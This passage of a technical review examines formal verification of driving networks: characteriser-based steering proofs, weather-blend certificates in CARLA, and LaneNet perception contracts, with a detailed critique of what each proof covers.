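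| Characteriser returns "no right bend" | γ: missing from the proof | 1 − α − β − γ: not relevant |

The dangerous cases are the right bends that the characteriser misses, which occur with probability γ. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is safe on any missed bends in the training data. A developer can check this condition by running the network on those images.

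The figure 1 − γ can be misleading. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 images show a right bend and the characteriser recognises 95 of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.5%. But the property concerns only right bends, and the proof does not cover 5% of those. A characteriser that never returned "right bend" would make the property trivially true and still give a probability of 90%. The share of right bends missed, γ / (α + γ), is more informative. Cheng and colleagues give neither figure for the Audi network.

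A more serious problem is that the characteriser depends on the network it is helping to check. Suppose a shadow or an old lane marking causes the network to process a right bend as if it were a left bend. The late neurons then have values typical of a left bend, and the network places the waypoint on the left. The characteriser receives the same values, so it probably returns "no right bend", which excludes the image from the proof even though the network fails on it. Dangerous images are therefore likely to be overrepresented among those the characteriser misses, so a small γ is less reassuring than it looks.

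The proof still rules out one kind of fault, in which the late layers represent a right bend correctly but the last few steps turn it into a waypoint on the far left. It cannot rule out faults in the earlier layers, where the harder task of detecting a bend from pixels takes place.

### What was proved and what was not

Cheng and colleagues proved that if the monitor raises no warning, the network cannot suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on when the road bends to the right. They suspect this is mainly due to an inherent limitation of the network, but they do not report an image on which it makes this mistake.

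There are at least three other possible reasons, and the published results do not show which is correct.

Even a perfect driver may violate the property. On a bend of radius R, the centre of the lane at a distance D ahead lies about D² / 2R to the side. For a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 2 km and a waypoint 20 m ahead, that is 10 cm. If the car is 10 cm to the right of the lane centre and parallel to the lane, the correct waypoint is straight ahead. Like other direction specifications, this one needs conditions on curvature and lateral offset to exclude such cases. Cheng and colleagues do not state how they distinguished a bend from a straight road, or steering right from going straight.

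The characteriser's other kind of mistake, β, may also be responsible. If the characteriser classifies some straight roads as right bends, the verifier has to show that the network doesn't go straight on them, which is impossible if the network works properly. These mistakes can prevent a proof, but they never make one invalid.

Finally, the ranges may be too loose. In the two-neuron example, the values n1 = 1 and n2 = 0.5 are in range and count as a right bend, yet they put the waypoint exactly straight ahead. The solver cannot determine whether any photograph produces these values. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a single box of ranges also includes the empty space between separate clusters of training images. Some later monitors give each cluster its own box, which would leave a verifier with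 a smaller region to check.

An engineer could investigate by looking for photographs that produce values similar to those the solver found. If the photographs show sharp right bends and the network directs the car straight on, the fault is real. If they show nearly straight roads, the specification or the characteriser needs to change. If there are no such photographs, the ranges are probably too loose.

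### Information that the late layers may have lost

For some conditions, Cheng and colleagues could not train a useful characteriser. When they tried to detect traffic in the adjacent lanes from the late neurons, the classifier did little better than chance. They explain this with the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network that reduces a large input to a small output gradually discards whatever the output does not need.

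This explanation is plausible for adjacent traffic, since the next waypoint in a lane seldom depends on the cars beside it. It does not explain the failed proof about going straight on, because placing the waypoint requires the direction of the bend, so the late layers should retain it.

The coin-flip result is also only weak evidence that the information is missing from the late layers. A small classifier can fail because it has too few training examples, or because the neurons encode the information in a form that it cannot extract. Training the same classifier on successively earlier layers would be a good test. If its accuracy rises steadily towards the input, the late layers have probably discarded the information. A developer could then attach the characteriser to an earlier layer, but the verifier would have more layers to analyse.

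Some properties may be provable even without the missing information. If a waypoint would be unsafe with a car in the left-hand lane, the verifier can try to rule it out for all values in range, whether or not a car is there. This stronger requirement may not hold, since moving left is sometimes reasonable when the lane is empty. Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples instead, by collecting more data or deliberately altering images.

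### Other learned conditions

Later researchers have used other learned models to define the input set. Parameshwaran and Wang trained an autoencoder, which compresses each simulated road image into a code of eight numbers and reconstructs the image from it. They sampled codes for right-steering images, enclosed them in a convex region and verified the steering for every image that the decoder can generate from that region. For two steering networks, α,β-CROWN proved all five properties on clean images in less than a second each. When they included brightness changes of up to 20%, the NVIDIA-style network failed one of the five.

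But they formally define a right-steering image as one for which the network under test steers right. The sampled images therefore satisfy the direction property by definition, and the proof only adds that the generated images between them do too. If the network steered left on some right bends, those images would be classed as left-steering.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) defines conditions with captions. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and fitted a linear map from an image classifier's late neurons to CLIP's own representation. One property was that whenever the classifier predicts "truck", the image fits "wheels" better than "ears". Like Cheng and colleagues, they verified only the end of the network, over ranges taken from data, and each check took at most a few seconds.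 The properties held only in small regions. Mangal and colleagues often traced the violations to noise in the ranges, which makes loose ranges a more plausible explanation for the Audi result as well. A caption could describe a right-hand bend, but they did not test a driving network, and their conditions still depend on the late neurons of the network under test.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this dependence by using a completely separate network to recognise the condition from the pixels. They recommend training it on different data and preferably giving it a different design, so the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks as a common reference.

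Xie and colleagues proved, for ten kinds of traffic sign, that whenever the separate network recognises a sign, the network under test classifies it correctly. For handwritten digits, every check that finished produced a counterexample. The traffic-sign proofs cover every possible image of 16 by 16 pixels, and Xie and colleagues think the proofs succeeded because the resolution was so low. A proof like this would also succeed if the separate network never recognised anything, so a developer has to check that it does recognise signs.

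The sign classifiers had only three hidden layers of 12 neurons each. If the recogniser is a separate network, the verifier has to analyse both networks from the pixels onward, so it can't use the shortcut that made the Audi network manageable.

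## Simulated steering in fog, at night and in low sun

A simulator can render the same stretch of road from the same camera position in clear weather and in fog. Such a pair of images gives a verifier a precisely defined set of inputs, so there is no need to train a classifier to recognise fog. In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues used pairs like these to bound how far fog, darkness and low sun could change the steering of four small networks. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and compared the bounds with laps that the same networks drove.

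### Two roads and four networks

One road is a highway loop, which the car drives in both directions. The other is a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road with tighter bends. A conventional controller steers the car through the arterial's two intersections, which Ghalan and colleagues excluded from every measurement. The car travels at a constant 20 mph. Its network receives five images a second and controls only the steering.

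For each road, a large teacher network first learned to imitate the conventional controller. It then drove the route itself, and whenever it wandered, the controller supplied the correct steering for that position as a new training example. Smaller students learned from the teacher and went through the same process. Ghalan and colleagues verified only the students, which have three convolutional and two fully connected layers:

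| Road | Name | Training images | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear-trained | clear only | 5,152 |
| Highway | mixed-trained | clear, fog, night, low sun | 15,456 |
| Arterial | clear-trained | clear only | 50,944 |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | clear, fog, night, low sun | 101,888 |

The student networks for the arterial are larger because they needed a bigger input image to keep the car in its lane. Good ones were still hard to produce. Ghalan and colleagues distilled another sixteen mixed-trained networks for the arterial and drove 83 laps with them under a stricter limit. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

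At night the headlights come on, so about a quarter of the pixels are brighter than in daylight and the rest are darker. On the arterial, low sun changes the image more than fog or night does, because the surrounding terrain puts the whole road in shadow.

### One number for the weather

Let x_clear be the clear image at one pose and x_cond the image in fog, at night or in low sun from the same pose. The input set is every blend of the two:

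x(s) = x_clear + s(x_cond − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

Here s is the strength of the disturbance. Suppose a pixel of asphalt has a brightness of 0.3 in clear weather and 0.6 in fog, while a pixel of lane paint goes from 0.9 to 0.7. At s = 0.5 their brightnesses are 0.45 and 0.8, so the contrast has dropped from 0.6 to 0.35. At s = 1 it is 0.1.

The smallest networks take colour images of 84 by 28 pixels, or 7,056 brightness values. A pixel box large enough to contain the foggy image would let all these values vary independently, whereas on the blend s determines every one of them.

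The blend can be given to a verifier as an extra layer at the front of the network, with a single input, s. The layer's weights are the differences between the two images, and its constants are the clear image. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes a similar layer for brightness, in which one added neuron shifts every pixel by the same amount. The same layer can also include pixel noise, but then every pixel can vary independently again.

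Ghalan and colleagues took the idea of such parameters from *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to image classifiers. For one classifier of small photographs, verification with pixel ranges proved the answer stable only for lightness shifts of up to 0.001, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Treating lightness as a single input raised this limit to 0.047, and splitting that input's range into pieces raised it to 0.244. A search found misclassifications at 0.263, so the limit could not be raised much further.

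Researchers had already checked steering networks against changes of this kind. Wang and colleagues proved their 30-degree property on all ten photographs when the contrast changed by 1%. When it could fall by up to half, they proved one case and found violations in two. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, needed no bounds, because a uniform brightness shift has only 511 possible settings if pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a program can run the network on each one. Ghalan and colleagues do not round their blends, so s can take infinitely many values and a program cannot try them all.

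A straight line of images also suits linear relaxation well. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier of this type verifies a set of images in one pass, its proof also covers every blend of those images. A straight line already contains every blend of its own images, so the proof doesn't have to cover any extra ones.

Blending two images cannot represent a change in the car's position. If the car moves sideways, a lane line moves across the image, but a blend of the views before and after the move shows two faint lines instead of one line halfway between them.

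### Whether a blend is a foggy image

Only the images at s = 0 and s = 1 are genuine renders. In the standard physical model of fog, the light from an object fades exponentially with distance, so distant parts of the scene disappear first. Suppose the full-strength fog lets through half the light from paint 10 m away and 3% from paint 50 m away. Fog half as dense would let through 71% and 18%. The nearby paint would then be 59% of the way to its appearance in the full-strength fog and the distant paint 85% of the way, so no single value of s can reproduce both.

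Ghalan and colleagues had first tried to generate the fog with that physical model. It reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well and accounted for about 85% of the variation in the road area. But the network reacted far more strongly to the modelled fog than to the rendered fog, so they abandoned the model. They concluded that an image can look foggy without affecting the steering as fog does.

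The same objection applies to the blends. Ghalan and colleagues report no comparison between steering on a half-strength blend and steering in fog that CARLA renders at an intermediate density. The proofs therefore cover full-strength fog and a family of synthetic images leading up to it. CARLA lets users adjust the fog density, so this comparison would be fairly easy to make.

They also considered a public dataset that pairs photographs taken in bad weather with clear views of the same places. The paired photographs come from separate drives, so camera position and traffic differ as well as the weather. Rain was unsuitable because CARLA's rain has a random element that changes over time, which a blend of two fixed images cannot represent.

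### From lane width to a steering tolerance

The specification limits how far the disturbance may move the steering away from its value on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues derived the limit from the width of the lane, using the bicycle-model displacement given earlier, v²·e·T² / 2L. Setting this equal to m, the 0.668 m between a centred car and the edge of its lane, and solving for the steering error e gives the tolerance:

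e = 2·L·m / (v²·T²)

With T = 1.85 s, this is the 0.84 degrees calculated earlier. The networks output steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.0120 in their units.

The horizon T is not a measurement like the margin, speed and wheelbase. It stands for how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 s based on the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane in the highway laps, and used the same value on the arterial.

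They report that the highway verdicts stay the same across a 1.7-fold range of T, which includes 1.5 s, a typical reaction time for a surprised human driver. That is weak support, since the network gets a new image every 0.2 s and has no human reaction time. The arterial results are more sensitive to T. With T = 1.5 s, the tolerance would be 1.28 degrees instead of 0.84, and several of the violations described below would fall within it.

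A developer could avoid the fitted horizon by placing the simulated car at different offsets and measuring how strongly the network steers back towards the centre. Under a constant steering error, a car with a working lane-keeping network drifts sideways until the network's correction cancels the error, then settles at that offset. If the network corrects by 4 degrees per metre of offset, an error of 0.84 degrees moves the car by 21 cm. At about 1.26 degrees per metre, the same error moves it by the whole margin.

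### One average for the whole lap

Ghalan and colleagues verified a pose at every eighth steering command. The poses are therefore 1.6 seconds, or about 14 m, apart, and a lap of the arterial has 133 of them. At each pose, the deviation is the steering on the blended image minus the steering on the clear image. A network is certified for a condition if

|average deviation over all poses| ≤ 0.0120, whatever strength each pose has

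They first applied the limit to the worst image. This rejected networks that drove well, because a large steering deviation that lasts for one image barely changes the car's path.

To bound the deviation at a pose, they split the range of s into 16 pieces, ran CROWN on each and took the worst result. A small change to the earlier two-pixel network shows why splitting the range matters and why checking only its two ends is not enough. The output is now y = h2 − 2·h1. In the clear image, x1 = 0.55 and x2 = 0.45, and in the disturbed image these values are swapped. The steering is 0 on both images, so a test of the two ends finds no deviation. Halfway between them, both pixels are 0.5 and the steering is 0.1 of the limit, or 7 degrees.

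If a verifier bounds this example in one piece, with a lower slope of 0 or 1 for the unstable neuron, it gets an upper limit of 0.2. If it splits the range at s = 0.5, it gets exactly 0.1. In the CARLA study, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance with only four pieces, so using 16 changed the verdict.

Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of 133 poses would make 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive. But the criterion is an average, which is largest when each term is largest, so a tester can find the worst combination by trying the ten strengths at each pose separately. This takes 1,330 runs of the network, which a graphics processor can finish in seconds. The proof's contribution beyond this test is to cover the strengths between those ten.

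### The verdicts

Each network drove three laps in each condition. It failed if any part of the car left the lane. Offsets in the table are the largest over the laps, with a margin of 0.668 m:

| Road and network | Condition | Driving | Largest offset | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | fog | stayed in lane | 0.40 m | certified |
| | night | left lane | | not certified |
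| | low sun | left lane | | not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | fog | stayed in lane | 0.11 m | certified |
| | night | stayed in lane | 0.26 m | certified |
| | low sun | stayed in lane | 0.16 m | certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | fog | left lane | | not certified |
| | night | left lane | | not certified |
| | low sun | left lane | | not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | fog | stayed in lane | 0.59 m | not certified |
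| | night | stayed in lane | 0.30 m | not certified |
| | low sun | stayed in lane | 0.67 m | certified |

All four networks also stayed in their lane in clear weather and have certificates for that condition. Those certificates are trivial because the clear image is the reference, so its deviation from the reference is always zero.

All six verdicts match the simulated driving on the highway, but Ghalan and colleagues had chosen the horizon using highway laps, so the arterial is the fairer test. Four of the six verdicts match there, one more than if the verifier had certified nothing.

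The results look better for the certified cases alone. The verifier issued five informative certificates, and the car stayed in its lane in all five cases. In one of them, with the mixed-trained network in low sun on the arterial, the car used the entire margin to the precision the paper gives, so a certificate doesn't mean that a car keeps a comfortable distance from the line.

In some clear-cut refusals, the computed bias reached up to four times the tolerance on the highway and 13 times the tolerance at night for the arterial network trained in clear conditions. The arterial figure corresponds to an average steering change of about 11 degrees over the lap.

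### Fog that changes every 14 metres

The verifier did not certify the mixed-trained arterial network in fog or at night, although the network stayed in its lane when driving in both. Ghalan and colleagues show that no sound verifier could have certified either case, so a loose bound was not the cause. For each condition, they found a list of strengths, one for each pose, at which the network's actual average deviation is outside the tolerance. The average is 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times, in the opposite direction, at night.

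Driving didn't reveal these violations because CARLA applies the same fog to the whole road, and no single fog strength took the average outside the tolerance. The specification also allows the strength to change between poses, for example from clear air to thick fog 14 m further on and then to thin fog. Such changes are somewhat realistic at night, when street lamps can change the light over similar distances, but it is hard to imagine fog changing that abruptly at every pose.

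A developer who cares only about uniform conditions could reuse the bounds the verifier has already computed. Suppose there are two poses, and the range of fog strengths is split into two pieces, weak and strong. The bounds, as multiples of the tolerance, are 1.5 for weak fog and 0.3 for strong fog at the first pose, and 0.4 and 1.6 at the second. If each pose can have its own strength, the worst average is (1.5 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.55, and the verifier does not certify the network. If both poses must have the same strength, the average is at most (1.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.95 for weak fog and (0.3 + 1.6) / 2 = 0.95 for strong fog, so the network passes.

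The calculation is sound for every uniform strength, because each strength lies in one of the pieces. Ghalan and colleagues searched for the worst uniform strength but report no proof about it. For the mixed-trained network, averaging within each piece first might replace the two refusals, in fog and at night, with certificates, though this may require more than 16 pieces.

### Failures that the average did not register

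The clear-trained network left the arterial lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. At full strength, its average deviation was only 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun. The deviation was largest at intermediate uniform strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues argue that these intermediate strengths, which fell between the test cases, explain the failures.

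The explanation doesn't work as it stands, because the car left the lane at full strength, where the average was inside the tolerance. A larger deviation at a strength the car never met cannot have pushed it out. The fog figure of 1.01 is also marginal, because shortening the horizon by 0.02 s would bring it back inside the tolerance.

The highway apparently has a similar case. In low sun, the clear-trained network left its lane, but its average deviation went outside the tolerance only for strengths that varied along the road. If so, the average deviation in the condition the car actually drove in was within tolerance in three of the five cases in which it left the lane. The verifier correctly refused all three, but each time because of images the car did not encounter.

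The intermediate deviations may still point to real weaknesses. A tester could check by rendering each view twice while the car drives, blending the two images at s = 0.41 and giving the network the result. Ghalan and colleagues leave tests at intermediate strengths for later work. If the weakness is real, a developer may be able to remove it. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same line between a clear image and a foggy one to repair a classifier of handwritten digits whose accuracy fell from 96.5% to 20% in fog. The paper's algorithm changes the classifier so that it provably gives the right answer at every point on the chosen lines.

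### How a lap average hides a bad bend

The three failures most likely happened because the steering error was concentrated in a few places. Between 74% and 79% of the arterial is straight, so bends make up roughly a quarter of it. If fog affected the steering only in the bends, a lap average of 0.69 would mean that the steering deviated by nearly three times the tolerance there. The same bicycle model predicts that a centred car with that error would leave its lane in about 1.1 seconds.

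The deviation on a single bend can far exceed the tolerance without changing the verdict. A right-angle bend with a radius of 25 m takes 4.4 seconds at 20 mph and contains about three of the 133 poses. If the deviation is ten times the tolerance at those three poses and zero elsewhere, the lap average is 0.23 of the tolerance, even though the car would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds.

When every pose has the same strength, errors can also cancel. A network that steers too far left in one bend and too far right in the next may have an average deviation close to zero. The certified bound prevents this because strength can vary between poses, and any pose that would cancel the others can be set to s = 0, where its deviation is zero. But the bound is still an average over the lap, so a certificate for the arterial, taken alone, would allow a deviation of 112 degrees at one pose, more than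 the difference between straight ahead and full lock.

An average over a couple of seconds would match the derivation better, because the derivation concerns an error that lasts 1.85 seconds. The current poses are too far apart, since a window of that length contains only one or two. Verifying every steering command would take eight times as much computing, which is practical if a lap takes a few minutes. The limit would then apply to each bend separately. Some networks that drive well might fail it, as they did when Ghalan and colleagues limited the worst single image, but averaging over about nine images would smooth out brief spikes.

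### Drift from the clear image, at recorded poses

The tolerance assumes that the car starts in the centre of its lane and that only the disturbance moves it. Even in clear weather, the clear-trained arterial network strayed up to 0.42 m from the centre, which left 0.25 m of its margin. At that point, an error of 0.37 of the tolerance, which is the network's average in full-strength low sun, would use up the remaining margin if it lasted 1.85 seconds in the same direction.

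The certificates concern stability, so they would also hold for a network that steered equally badly in clear weather and in fog. Ghalan and colleagues rely on the clear-weather laps to show that each network can drive its route. The laps are reasonable evidence for that route, but they are tests rather than proof.

The choice of poses is a bigger gap. The images come from positions along the path the car drove, usually near the centre of the lane. Suppose fog hides the lane markings completely and the network responds by steering straight ahead. On a straight road with the car centred, it also steers straight in clear weather, so the deviation is zero and the network passes. But if a gust of wind pushes the car 40 cm to the left, the network no longer steers back. The certificate doesn't cover this failure, because no image in the set shows the car 40 cm off centre.

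Rendering more poses at each place would let the verifier check whether the network still corrects the car's position in fog. With five offsets and five headings at each place, there would be 25 times as many images to verify, and the work for one condition would take hours instead of minutes. The proof would hold only at the chosen offsets, though, because blending images from two camera positions does not show the road from a position between them. To cover the offsets in between, a developer would need a calculation like the one Yang and Rinard made for their painted road.

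### Why a large network took only minutes

The largest CARLA network has 101,888 ReLUs, more than the 82,669 neurons in a copy of DAVE-2 tested with Neurify in 2019. Neurify ran for over five hours per property on that copy without producing an answer. In the CARLA study, a complete verdict for one condition took a few minutes on one graphics processor. On the arterial, each verdict required 2,128 separate bounds (133 × 16), so even if a verdict took ten minutes, each bound took less than 0.3 seconds.

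The comparison is rough because the hardware, the verifier and the number of layers all differed. Having only one input makes the bounds tighter, and a verifier can tighten them further with little computation, since splitting the range of s into 16 pieces takes only 16 runs. A single run of CROWN is not much faster, though, because the program still has to process every layer.

When only one input quantity, s, varies, a verifier can compute the output exactly. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) follow a network along a straight line between two images, with s as the position on the line. Each neuron's input in the first layer is a linear function of s, so each ReLU switches on or off at most once. Because the layer is linear between switching points, the next layer can be treated the same way. The result is a list of segments on which the whole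 network is linear, and the highest and lowest outputs must therefore occur at the ends of segments. The modified two-pixel network has two segments, which meet at s = 0.5.

For a fixed number of layers, the number of segments grows at most polynomially with the number of neurons per layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the calculation often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. Applied to the CARLA networks, it would replace each pose's computed interval with the exact range, which would rule out loose bounds as the cause of a refusal.

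Verification along a one-dimensional line of images can still be slow if the line is long. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) verified the 138-million-parameter VGG16 network on parts of lines that led from a photograph of a bell pepper to an altered copy that fooled the network. Each proof took about a minute but covered at most a five-millionth of a line, so a whole line would take more than nine years at that rate. Tran and colleagues name the size of the input set as the most important factor in performance, and complain that the literature concentrates on network size.

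Network design still affects the result, since the deeper CARLA networks had looser bounds. But a smaller network is not necessarily easier to certify. Shrinking the arterial network widened its bounds for fog, possibly because a smaller network copies its teacher less smoothly and its steering really does change more in fog. If so, improving the verifier would not narrow the bounds.

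## Keeping in lane with LaneNet: a proof built on measured perception error

The CARLA certificates don't show whether a car that has drifted will steer back. Hsieh, Li and colleagues at the University of Illinois studied this question in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022, first posted in 2021). They calculated how wrong the estimates of offset and heading could be before the car drifts further, and then measured how wrong a real lane detector is.

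The simulated car, a small electric Polaris GEM e2, drives at a constant 2.8 m/s (about 6 mph) on a straight road with lanes 4 m wide. Its lane detector, LaneNet, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. LaneNet has two 18-layer sub-networks, which find the pixels that belong to lane markings and sort them into separate lines. Ordinary code then fits a curve to each line, converts the curves to a view from above and computes the car's offset and heading error. To verify the whole process from the pixels, a tool would have to bound the outputs of both sub-networks and the curve fitting over nearly 400,000 brightness values.

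### The Stanley steering law

The controller computes the steering angle from the two estimates with the Stanley law:

δ = −(ψ + arctan(K·d / v))

Here v is the speed and K is a gain set to 0.45. The controller limits the result to about 35 degrees either way. Hsieh and colleagues write the law without the minus sign because they count offset and heading error as positive to the right.

The arctangent is the angle at which the car should approach the centre of the lane. For a car 1 m to the left of the centre, it is 9.1 degrees. If that car is parallel to the lane, the law steers 9.1 degrees to the right, and once the car points 9.1 degrees to the right, the law steers straight ahead. The approach angle shrinks as the car gets closer to the centre.

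### How wrong an estimate may be

Hsieh and colleagues combine offset and heading error into one number, the tracking error:

V = √(d² + ψ²)

with d in metres and ψ in radians. When the estimates are exact, the Stanley law never lets V grow. The car starts no more than 1.2 m from the centre and 15 degrees from the lane's direction, so V is at most 1.23. If V never grows after that, the offset cannot exceed 1.23 m. The centre of the front axle then stays inside the lane, whose edge is 2 m from the centre.

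An estimate is therefore acceptable if the steering it produces does not increase the true V over the next 0.1-second step. Checking this requires only the steering law and a version of the bicycle model, not images.

Hsieh and colleagues divide the possible poses into a grid of cells. In their example cell, the car is 0.9 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre and points 12 to 15 degrees to the left. The strictest pose in this cell is 0.9 m and 12 degrees. If the estimates are exact, the law steers 12 + 8.2 = 20.2 degrees to the right at this pose. With the published constants, V does not grow if the car steers at least 10.7 degrees to the right, which leaves a margin of 9.5 degrees.

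The heading estimate can be up to 9.5 degrees too small without V growing if the offset estimate is exact. If the heading estimate is exact, the offset estimate can be more than a metre too small. LaneNet could even place the car 14 cm to the right of the centre without V growing.

### A circle of acceptable estimates

Hsieh and colleagues next find a simple set of estimates that are all acceptable. They run LaneNet on images from the cell and use linear regression to predict its average estimate for each true pose. This average is the centre of a circle, so the method allows for a systematic bias. A solver then searches all poses in the cell for the estimate closest to the centre that would let V grow, and the radius is set just below that distance. This took between 7 and 10 seconds per cell.

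If LaneNet were right on average in the example cell, the radius would be about 0.16, which allows an error of 16 cm in offset or 9 degrees in heading. The limit on offset is much stricter than necessary, because the circle gives a metre and a radian equal weight, while the steering law responds about six times as strongly to a radian. If LaneNet's heading estimates were instead three degrees too small on average, this bias would shrink the radius to about 0.11.

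Each cell's circle is constructed so that no estimate inside it can make V grow. Hsieh and colleagues confirmed this with CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs. They replaced LaneNet with a function that can return any estimate in the circle and checked the controller's code together with the car's motion. The code can differ slightly from the formula, for example by using a two-argument arctangent to avoid dividing by zero.

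### How often LaneNet stays inside the circle

Hsieh and colleagues then measured how often LaneNet's estimates fall inside the circles, using at least 300 simulated images for each cell. The images show straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. The grid always divides offset into eight columns, each 0.3 m wide, and divides heading into 5, 10 or 20 rows.

On the finest grid, 8 by 20, several cells reached more than 90% agreement. Smaller cells help because the regression fits LaneNet's behaviour more closely and because one difficult pose restricts fewer of its neighbours. Agreement also rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads, because LaneNet's estimates varied less on those images.

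Agreement was poor in two corners of the grid, where the car is near the edge of the lane and points away from the centre. The example cell, the outermost in one of these corners, has a generous margin of 9.5 degrees, so LaneNet itself probably caused the poor agreement. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, studied the same car and found that LaneNet often fails at such poses, after which the controller steers the car off the road. They call the system with its current network "evidently not safe".

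Agreement was also close to zero around the centre of the lane, for a different reason. If the car is exactly centred and parallel to the lane, V is zero and any steering increases it, so the estimates have to be perfect. If the car is parallel but 5 cm to the left, the law should steer 0.46 degrees to the right. A heading estimate that is wrong by half a degree can make it steer left instead, which increases V. In some cells, even LaneNet's average estimate is unacceptable. The circle is then empty, and the proof for that cell is trivial because it covers no estimates.

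The first version of the study used a different tracking error, |ψ + arctan(K·d / v)|, which is zero whenever the car is heading for the centre at the ideal angle. Agreement was therefore low along a band of poses instead of only around the centre.

Hsieh and colleagues consider the failure at the centre less of a problem because a car that is centred and aligned is safe. It is safe at that moment, but a working controller brings the car to these cells, where the guarantee doesn't hold. They therefore tried a looser requirement that lets V grow as long as it stays below 1.27. This removed the poor cells at the centre but not those in the corners.

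Under the looser requirement, every estimate LaneNet makes counts as agreement when the car is within 1 m of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction. The car moves only 28 cm per step, so no estimate can push V above 1.27 in a single step from there. But three steps at full lock would turn a car that started parallel to the lane by almost 16 degrees, taking it outside the grid, where there are no circles and no measurements. A complete proof would need either a separate limit on heading or cells for every pose with V below 1.27, which includes headings of up to 73 degrees.

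### The proved part and the sampled part

Hsieh and colleagues proved that V does not grow if LaneNet's estimate lies in the circle for the car's true pose. The car therefore stays in its lane if this is true at every step and the car never leaves the grid. They measured how often LaneNet's estimates lie in the circles but did not prove that they always do. They describe this condition on the estimates as "a strong assumption".

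They give two reasons for accepting it. First, nobody knows exactly how the image depends on the car's position, the light and the road surface, so a mathematical proof about the camera would make no sense. Second, proving that the circles contain every output would be at least as hard as verifying the network, and LaneNet was larger than any network in the 2021 verification competition. Developers were already putting such networks into safety-critical systems, so Hsieh and colleagues looked for a practical method that could be used without a full proof.

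The second reason has weakened as verifiers have improved, although they still handle very large networks only on small input sets. The first still applies to real roads, though not to Yang and Rinard's painted road.

The measurements are also less precise than the proof. With 300 images per cell, the true agreement is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured figure, with 90% confidence. A measured 90% therefore establishes a true agreement of at least about 84%, and a measured 100% at least about 94%. The confidence level applies to each cell separately, so in a grid of 80 cells the true agreement could be below the bound in about eight of them.

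A proof that requires every estimate to be inside its circle needs far higher agreement than this. The controller takes ten estimates a second. If misses were independent, 90% agreement would give a three-second drive only a 4% chance of keeping every estimate inside. A 90% chance of an hour without a miss would require a miss rate of at most about three in a million. To be 95% confident of that rate, a tester would need about a million images without a miss.

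Estimates outside the circle are not necessarily dangerous, though, because the circle excludes many acceptable estimates and a single bad step moves the car very little. Hsieh and colleagues ran 50 three-second simulations, replacing LaneNet's estimates with random ones from the circles. On average, the car's true tracking error stayed close to its error with LaneNet. This suggests that the circles are a fair model of LaneNet's typical behaviour, but provides little evidence about its worst estimates.

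They also warn against reading the agreement as a probability that the car is safe. They drew the test poses uniformly from each cell, but a real car spends most of its time near the centre, and their two lighting conditions are not a sample of real weather.

### Perception contracts

In 2023, Astorga and colleagues introduced the term "perception contract" for this kind of agreement between the network and the rest of the system. A contract specifies which estimates are allowed for each true pose. Every allowed estimate must keep the car within the safety requirement, and a solver can check this. The network must also produce only allowed estimates. As in the earlier study, Astorga and colleagues could test this second condition but not prove it.

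Their contracts are decision trees of simple inequalities on the true and estimated values, and can describe more complicated shapes than a circle. Each contract has to include every acceptable estimate that LaneNet produced on the training images. At constant speed and with a relaxed requirement, their program found such a contract for 38 of 40 regions, taking about 94 seconds per region. Circles took about 5 seconds but left out many acceptable estimates. In regions where all of LaneNet's training estimates were acceptable, the circles included 95% of them on average. In the other regions they included only 51%, and in the worst one they included none. Some of the low agreement in the earlier study is therefore due to the use of circles.

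Even the part that a solver checks has a small gap. Rounding and approximated trigonometry sometimes made the solver return counterexamples that the contract already excluded. If none were genuine, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, but noted that they had not technically proved it safe.

A contract can also reveal an error that is harmless only in the current conditions. In one image, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. LaneNet detected only two lanes, so the controller kept the car's heading instead of steering right. This did not violate the safety requirement at low speed, but it would have at a higher speed. A contract that covers a range of speeds flags the estimate in both cases.

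*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later extended perception contracts to a landing aircraft and a racing drone. If the proof fails, its algorithm narrows the range of conditions, such as the light, until the proof succeeds or the algorithm finds a counterexample. For the aircraft, it identified a low sun as a possible cause of failure. A lane-keeping developer could use the same procedure to find the weather and light in which a system should be allowed to drive.

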